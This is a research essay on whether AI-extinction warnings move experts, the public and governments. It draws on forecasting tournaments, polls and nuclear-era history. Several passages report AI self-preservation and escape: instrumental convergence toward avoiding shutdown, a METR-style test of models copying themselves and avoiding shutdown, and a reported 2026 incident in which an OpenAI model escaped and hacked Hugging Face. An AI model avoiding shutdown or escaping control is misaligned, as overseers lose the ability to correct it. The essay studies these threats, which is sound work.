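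The marketing charge is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful enough to be worth buying. Like Orchinik and Rand's warning, it questions the speaker's motives without rebutting any argument. Their warning halved the effect of the conversation, and the marketing charge might be effective for the same reason, although people may be quicker to suspect a chatbot than a human being. The charge doesn't fit many of the people giving warnings. An executive has a product to sell, but MIRI wants to shut the industry down, and someone who resigns from an AI company to criticise it gives up a salary. A claim can also be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it, though listeners then have a reason to look for evidence from someone without that motive.

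In Engagious's focus groups, AI executives' warnings left conservatives unconvinced, but the Hugging Face break-in horrified many participants. This hints that a speaker's motives matter, because participants may have suspected the executives of self-promotion. They may instead have disliked the executives for other reasons, or found an event more convincing than an opinion.

Roniger, Hoes and Gilardi, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares did not test labels such as "doomer" or "marketing", so we can't tell from their results how much harm the labels do. The claim that these labels turn audiences against AI warnings is inferred from research on other subjects.

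Researchers could directly test the effect of the marketing charge by telling half of the participants that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products, and giving the other half a neutral text about the industry. Everyone would then read the same warning, attributed at random either to an AI executive or to a researcher who had resigned. If the charge weakened only the executive's warning, it would have made people more discerning about motives. If it weakened both equally, it would have made them suspicious of anyone who warns about AI.

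### Preparing people for reassurance

Advocates can use the same methods against the industry. They could warn audiences that companies will point to their safety teams, published tests and voluntary promises, and explain what each leaves out. They could also answer the charge that warnings are marketing before critics raise it, by conceding that executives have something to sell and then quoting people who don't.

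Advocates run the same risk of creating general suspicion. People who learn to discount everything an AI company says may ignore a true report that engineers have fixed a danger. They may also ignore a company's admission that its system has escaped control, which is the kind of evidence advocates most want people to believe.

If critics and advocates both succeed, many people will believe neither the warnings nor the reassurances. This would hurt campaigns for a worldwide halt more than campaigns for testing and audits, which people can support without fearing extinction.

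## Can argument move experts who disagree about the risk?

Informed people who disagree about AI risk barely change their estimates, even after arguing with each other for dozens of hours. AI researchers who have not thought much about catastrophe seem easier to persuade, although the evidence is mostly their own answers to a yes-or-no question.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants competed in teams for cash, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with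 incentives for predicting accurately and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between experts and superforecasters, although the organisers had hoped that each group would learn from the other. The median expert finished with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster with 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups differed more about AI than about the other threats. AI experts put extinction by AI at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, yet they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

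Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of argument. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the case for AI extinction and could not absorb it in a couple of months while forecasting a dozen other things. One participant said they had not noticed anyone with deep knowledge of machine learning, and another said that discussion within teams had declined. If the critics were right, a longer debate about AI alone, with better-informed participants, should have brought the two sides closer.

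### Eight weeks on a single question

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

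The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

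| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
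| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

After eight weeks, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics had put in more time but changed their estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain only part of that fall. Three of the six credited the growing response of governments and the public to AI risk, a fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth now thought an AI takeover might leave survivors. The sixth gave no reason.

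One of those who credited the public response cut their P(doom) from 60% to 30%, citing a change in public awareness that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures". They probably meant the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published the day before the project ended. If so, a warning lowered this person's estimate by making a slowdown of AI research seem more likely.

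Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and each side's list of the other's arguments closely matched the list the other side gave. But the research team judged the match itself, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Participants may also have been able to list the other side's arguments without seeing why that side found them convincing.

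Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But many of those scholars had run new studies together, while the AI forecasters could only consider each other's reasoning. The institute had also chosen its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

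### Researchers who were new to the arguments

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Those who disagreed often expected engineers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing.

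Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 14 people, said it had led them to do something new at work. However, as *Predicting Research Interest in AI Alignment* shows, the follow-up was an emailed yes-or-no question that did not ask which way beliefs had moved or by how much, so someone who had become less worried could truthfully answer yes. Few of the people invited had agreed to be interviewed, and Gates thinks this tilted the sample towards friendly people, who may also be readier to tell an interviewer that the conversation mattered.

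Gates also asked 58 of the researchers during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share among all the researchers was probably lower. In a clearer sign of changed views, nine of the 30 who said at some point that nobody would build human-level AI also gave a date for it, apparently later in the same conversation.

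What researchers read may matter as well as whom they talk to. Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers picked at random from conference authors. The researchers preferred technical texts written for, and usually by, people in machine learning to philosophical ones. But they rated how much they liked and agreed with each text, which, as in AI Impacts' poll, may be a poor guide to whether a text raises concern. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* hoped someone would find or write texts that both persuaded this audience and stated the most pressing concerns directly.

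### Does scepticism come from ignorance?

Many AI researchers have never studied the case for catastrophe. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Much of the argument for an AI takeover depends on it. A third of respondents knew equally little about the alignment problem.

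The people who knew least about these concepts also tended to worry least. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, explaining the basic ideas to AI researchers would be an easy way to raise concern.

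There are two reasons to doubt this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so worry may lead to knowledge rather than knowledge to worry. Part of the pattern may also come from the few professional safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are much more worried than other respondents. Even with them included, the links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

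The 2023 collaboration counts against Field's inference more directly. Its sceptics spent about two working weeks on the arguments, could restate them well, and still put the risk at roughly one in a thousand. But most of them were generalist forecasters, so their response doesn't show how a machine-learning engineer would react to the same reading. Ten self-described experts at the Harvard book event also gave no sign of becoming more worried, but they are too few to settle the question.

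### Why the two sides stayed apart

The sceptics and the concerned participants started from different assumptions about what would happen by default. Sceptics tended to think the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and thought people would survive alongside a more intelligent species only if many things went right.

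These starting points can lead to very different estimates, as an example with invented numbers shows. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the risk is about 67%. Both calculations are correct, so choosing between them means deciding whether survival or extinction is the default, and evidence about how quickly AI is improving doesn't settle that.

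The table supports this explanation. The groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most mental work this century, and their totals for very bad outcomes over 1,000 years were close. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become dominant and whether it would have any reason to kill everyone. Field found a similar division between respondents who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent they can't. But this finding is weaker evidence about causes, because "AIs will be tools without their own goals" and "we can always just turn off our AIs" partly express the same opinion.

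Another possibility is that the two sides trust different kinds of evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI systems actually behave dangerously. One complained of risk assessments based on "thought experiments not evidence". Several of Field's respondents raised similar objections to the warnings they read, and Gates's readers preferred technical texts, which also fits this explanation. Unlike the first explanation, this one implies that a better essay would do little to persuade such people, while a demonstration might do a lot.

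Group loyalty has the least direct support. When the 22 participants considered what might change their estimates, the sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether prominent alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the answer would make no difference to them.

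People might follow their own side out of loyalty, or because they trust its reasoning and assume it has learned something important. Rosenberg's team think the second explanation is more likely. Six concerned participants moved towards the other side and none moved away from it, which also suggests that loyalty was not very strong. A study could test this by showing people the reasons someone gave for a change of mind while hiding which side that person came from, but none of these studies did so.

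### Can events do what argument could not?

Participants suggested about 250 developments that might change their minds, and the institute collected forecasts on 33 of the most promising, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

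The calculation for one pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, shows why the figure is so low. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Together they thought a positive finding about 22% likely, so the expected gap was only about one percentage point smaller than the original 22.7. Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing happens by 2030, rather than from sceptics raising theirs.

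Evidence can move sceptics even when their expected change is low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic said that a positive finding would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times its starting level, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. One surprising test result could therefore move sceptics like these more than 80 hours of discussion did.

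In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped and hacked Hugging Face. This is the kind of real-world behaviour the sceptics said they wanted to see, though the escape doesn't by itself establish all three abilities in the METR question. The sceptics also had replies ready. One had said in advance that models might pass such a test "only barely", that passing would not require harming anyone, and that the alarm would lead people to build better safeguards.

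People are also poor at predicting how they will respond to events. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but within weeks several lowered them because of the political response to GPT-4. The institute asked what they would think if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, this was among the most alarming possibilities for the group. When they spent about an hour on it, the median participant said it would make them less worried, although individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

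Events have not yet shown which side deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the experts as poor forecasters, even though the experts' knowledge gave them no clear advantage over those three years. The questions covered other threats as well as AI, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

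## Have years of warnings moved public opinion on AI?

Americans worry more about AI than they did in 2021, but most of the increase happened by 2023, and very few voters put AI among their top issues. Warnings may have caused part of the increase, but polls can't show how much, because ChatGPT, fears about jobs, anger over data centres and real AI incidents could also have raised concern.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

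Our World in Data points out that few pollsters have kept asking the same question about AI for long. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives figures since 2021 on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm or more good.

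| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |

In all three series, the last figure in the table is no higher than the first 2023 figure. The only large rise in Pew's series came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The timing fits both the warnings of spring 2023 and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

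The YouGov series is the most relevant to warnings of extinction, and it doesn't show worry increasing as warnings accumulate. The first poll came 12 days after the pause letter, too late to show what people thought before it. The Center for AI Safety published its statement in May, but in November YouGov found slightly less concern than in April. A year later, according to MarketingProfs, concern had dropped to 36%. That ten-point fall is too large to be chance, although it might have been larger without the warnings.

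YouGov found that concern had recovered to 43% by June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *AI 2027* appeared between the March and June polls, but so did much other AI news. Some of the rise may also be due to chance, since the June poll surveyed about 1,100 people and had a margin of error of about four points.

People who say they are "very concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or unlikely but terrible. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check YouGov's result with different wording. It asked about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, so its results would be a better baseline for tracking belief. Repeating the questions now would show whether people think extinction more likely than they did in 2023.

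### Four polls on extinction in 2026

Four polls asked about extinction in 2026, in different ways. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the online magazine The Argument, surveyed 3,008 registered voters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a fourth, of 2,545 adults, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

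| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June | The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| 13 to 15 September | Politico and Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| 9 to 13 October | ABC, Post and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

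Differences in wording explain these figures much better than a trend would, since a trend would mean that fear nearly tripled over the summer and then halved within weeks. Politico's 63% includes 26% who called the risk "moderate". The other 37% called it "significant" or "almost certain", close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in October. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned". It seems that about a third of Americans give a strong answer when pollsters offer them one, and that the headline figure depends on how many milder answers the pollster adds.

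Even strong poll answers may overstate what people believe. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", while the typical American in Coleman's study put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. People who would hesitate to write down 95% may still pick "almost certain" from a list.

Similar problems affect general questions about AI. Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask whether AI does more harm than good. In May, 39% of Americans told Gallup that it did more harm, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll. But Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. The questions also differ in scope, as Gallup asks about society and Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives.

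AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the alternatives matter within a single survey. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies:

| Policy | Alternative | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
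| The same ban | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% |

Using the same survey, a campaigner could report that most voters want to stop more powerful AI and an opponent could report that only one in five do. Polls about a pause have the same weakness. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing development and 31% favoured continuing, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many of Politico's 48% might have preferred a slowdown if offered one.

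The institute argues for binding rules and recruited its voters from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that such panels can give badly wrong results, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. The institute's results by age give some reason for caution. It found that 41% of its youngest voters and 73% of its oldest were more concerned than excited, while Pew's survey in the same month found 55% and 59%. Panel bias matters less for the comparison of wordings, since the same panels supplied all the answers. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, but a bias that stays the same from year to year would not create a false trend.

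### Few voters rank AI among their top issues

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed it as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction without ranking AI in their top two, about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in 17 of all voters. The percentages are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who expect AI to end humanity are hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading political issue.

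A voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, still cares about it, so the headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. In a Fox News poll from the same weeks, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

The Argument's poll was conducted once, before the summer's incidents, so it can't show whether salience has changed. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls barely indicated how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

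Voters may also rank AI low because they feel powerless. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job. He brought up the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### Distrust of AI executives

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and 3% had a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% called such warnings marketing. These results suggest that a sizeable minority accept the charge that the warnings are marketing, and that many people think executives are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it.

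People who take that view have a reason to want outside control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But many Americans doubt the people who would impose the standards. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Warnings that call for government action may therefore be less effective, because people may doubt that the action would work (low response efficacy).

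When Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% who fear for human survival may be thinking of war or terrorism, whereas MIRI warns about a system nobody can control.

### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties.

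Worry about extinction has split in a similar way, with concern rising only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. In the October ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans.

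If warnings were the main cause, they must have worked on liberals but not conservatives. That is possible, because people can respond differently to the same warning depending on who gives it. Party loyalty is another likely cause. Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally worried about AI in 2025, after a nine-point gap in 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency between those surveys. He has since called the warnings a "hoax", which may make Republicans who trust him worry less and Democrats who dislike him worry more.

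Democratic and Republican voters still agree on much about AI. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and 44% of Trump voters favoured a pause. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. However, supporting an off switch requires no sacrifice from respondents, and the institute asked them to agree or disagree without offering an alternative. Republicans might be less supportive if the question mentioned falling behind China.

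### People who fear AI go on using it

Worry about AI has grown fastest among young adults, most of whom use chatbots. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%. In Gallup's polls over the same years, the share of this age group who said AI does more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%.

Young people who keep using AI may still mean what they say about it, because whether one person uses a chatbot for an essay doesn't noticeably change the chance of extinction. A person can find AI useful and still want a law that restrains every company at once, just as a driver can want stricter limits on exhaust fumes. In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people aren't worried, though it shows that their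 worry hasn't led them to boycott AI.

Using AI may also change what people think of it. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that it would have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. Enthusiasts are more likely to become regular users, so the gap doesn't show that use reassures people. The growing worry among young adults suggests that any reassurance is limited.

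### Warnings, incidents, jobs and data centres

The AI incidents of July to September 2026 came too late to explain the changes in Gallup's survey, which ended on 11 May, or in Pew's, which ended on 28 June. Quinnipiac polled before and after them, in March and September. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, so neither the incidents nor the warnings that followed them seem to have changed people's answers. But someone horrified by an AI system that escaped and hacked other computers might not expect it to affect their own daily life. Repeating a question about human survival would be a better test.

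Fear of unemployment fits the timing better. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. It rose by 17 points among Democrats and fell by two among Republicans, a pattern similar to that for general concern about AI. But the 2025 figures don't fit. Worry about extinction rose that spring, yet in June only 31% of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their industry, down from 48% the previous August.

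Data centres have given people another reason to dislike AI. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building more of them in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Someone angry about an electricity bill may answer every poll question about AI negatively, including one about extinction.

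These causes also affect one another. A warning may lead people to see a hacking incident as a sign of worse to come, and such an incident may lead newspapers to print warnings they would otherwise have ignored. It is therefore more useful to ask whether opinion would have changed as much without the warnings than to ask what percentage of the change each cause produced, since those percentages may make little sense.

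### How pollsters could isolate the effect of a warning

The simplest test would be to ask similar samples the same question just before and just after a prominent warning. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* comes close, since it followed a week of warnings in September 2026, but several warnings and reports of incidents arrived together, so their effects can't be separated. Public First began its poll for Politico the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Its 63% figure can't show the essay's effect without an earlier poll that used the same wording.

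Polls would also have to be large to detect the effect of a single warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning reaches 30% of adults and makes one in ten of them newly worried. National concern would rise by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, pollsters would need to survey about 4,300 people before the warning and another 4,300 after it, even with perfectly random samples. With 1,000 people in each poll, they would probably miss any rise smaller than about six points. Existing polls may therefore have missed real effects of single warnings, though an effect that small would matter only if it lasted or if later warnings added to it.

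Pollsters could learn more by asking about several dangers at once. If warnings about extinction persuaded people by their arguments, worry about extinction should rise more than worry about jobs or electricity prices. If all three rose together, people would more likely be souring on AI in general. Researchers could also compare towns near planned data centres with similar towns elsewhere, or compare workers whose jobs AI can do and those whose jobs it can't. If worry about extinction rose equally in all these groups, data centres and unemployment would be poor explanations for the rise.

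Questioning the same people repeatedly would help, because pollsters could see who had changed their minds and ask what they had heard. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked two samples matching questions, one in February and March and the other mostly before the summer's incidents became news. A third round would show how opinion changed afterwards, but it would not separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings.

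Polls from October show that the worry lasted at least a few weeks beyond the September headlines. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Roser's comparison of five surveys, published in November, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

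## Do warning movements change what governments do?

Warning movements can change what leaders say and force them to respond, but it is much harder to show that they change policy. In the early 1980s about 72% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but historians still disagree about whether the freeze campaign changed what President Ronald Reagan did. American lawmakers proposed far more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, but ChatGPT may explain the increase better than warnings of extinction do.

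### What *The Day After* did to its audience

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze had obtained copies beforehand and organised viewing parties, vigils and public meetings. Supporters of Reagan's arms policy feared that the film would frighten people into demanding disarmament.

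For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They found no change in views of nuclear war and weapons. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The only unexpected result was a shift in Reagan's favour.

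A survey that began earlier found much more change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The film and the surrounding controversy changed how much nuclear war was on people's minds. People also became more pessimistic about surviving a war and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This fits poorly with Witte's prediction that people who feel powerless will turn away from a frightening subject.

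The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that polls missed the film's effects because they asked mainly about government policy. Some people may also have changed their minds before Crossen's team made their first calls, because newspapers and politicians had already been arguing about the film for weeks. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not watched the film, which they attribute partly to that publicity. But other news, such as the dispute over new American missiles in Europe, could also have affected both groups.

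The film also had few people left to persuade, since most Americans already supported the freeze. A film about a less familiar danger might change more opinions, but even a huge audience and a frightening story may not produce new demands on the government.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

A film could influence policy without changing public opinion if it persuaded a leader. Reagan saw *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before it was broadcast. He wrote in his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. In a fortieth-anniversary article also titled *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his words and policy.

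The political scientist Beth Fischer made a fuller case that Reagan reversed his approach to the Soviet Union. On 31 October 1983 the deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, called Soviet conduct the greatest threat to the world's security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan instead stressed the superpowers' common interests and said the greatest threat was nuclear war. Fischer attributes the change to shocks that autumn, including the film, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, and a NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow.

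The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, a review of Fischer's book, offers another explanation, which is that Reagan was carrying out an old plan. He had argued since the 1970s that the United States should first rebuild its strength and then seek peace, and he began his January speech by declaring that the rebuilding had succeeded. The timing is also evidence against giving the film much of the credit, because Dam gave his hostile speech after Reagan had seen the film. Still, a president's change of mind could take weeks to show up in his officials' speeches.

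Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. He also ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his proposed missile shield, because he thought it was the best hope of preventing a war. A warning can therefore convince a leader that the danger is real and still lead to a policy the campaigners did not ask for. The same could happen with AI if a president who feared superintelligence decided that the United States had to build it first.

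### The nuclear freeze and the dispute over its success

The freeze campaign is a better test than the film, because it made a specific demand and pressed it for years. In 1979 the disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the idea spread through churches, unions and town meetings. In autumn 1982 voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next spring, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

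Wittner nevertheless thinks the campaign succeeded. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He started saying this 18 months before he saw *The Day After*, so the film cannot have prompted it. In autumn 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner also credits Western campaigners with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev, who met them often and said his new thinking had absorbed their demands.

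The remark to Shultz is stronger evidence than the order of events, because Reagan himself connected the proposal to political pressure. Gorbachev's testimony deserves more caution, because he gave it in a newspaper interview and had reason to please Western peace movements.

Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. In 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, so he did not get that goal from the freeze campaign. His arms build-up continued despite the protests. The movement had also lost much of its strength before his second term, when he reached the major agreements with Gorbachev, so anyone who credits public pressure for them has to explain the delay. Wittner's best answer is that Reagan had already committed himself in public and needed only a Soviet leader who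 would negotiate.

Peterson also points to the recession. Unemployment rose from 7.2% in December 1980 to 10.8% two years later, while Reagan raised military spending and cut social programmes. Some Americans may have backed the freeze because they disliked those priorities, rather than because campaigners had frightened them about nuclear war. If so, a government could weaken such a movement by fixing the economy, without changing its weapons policy.

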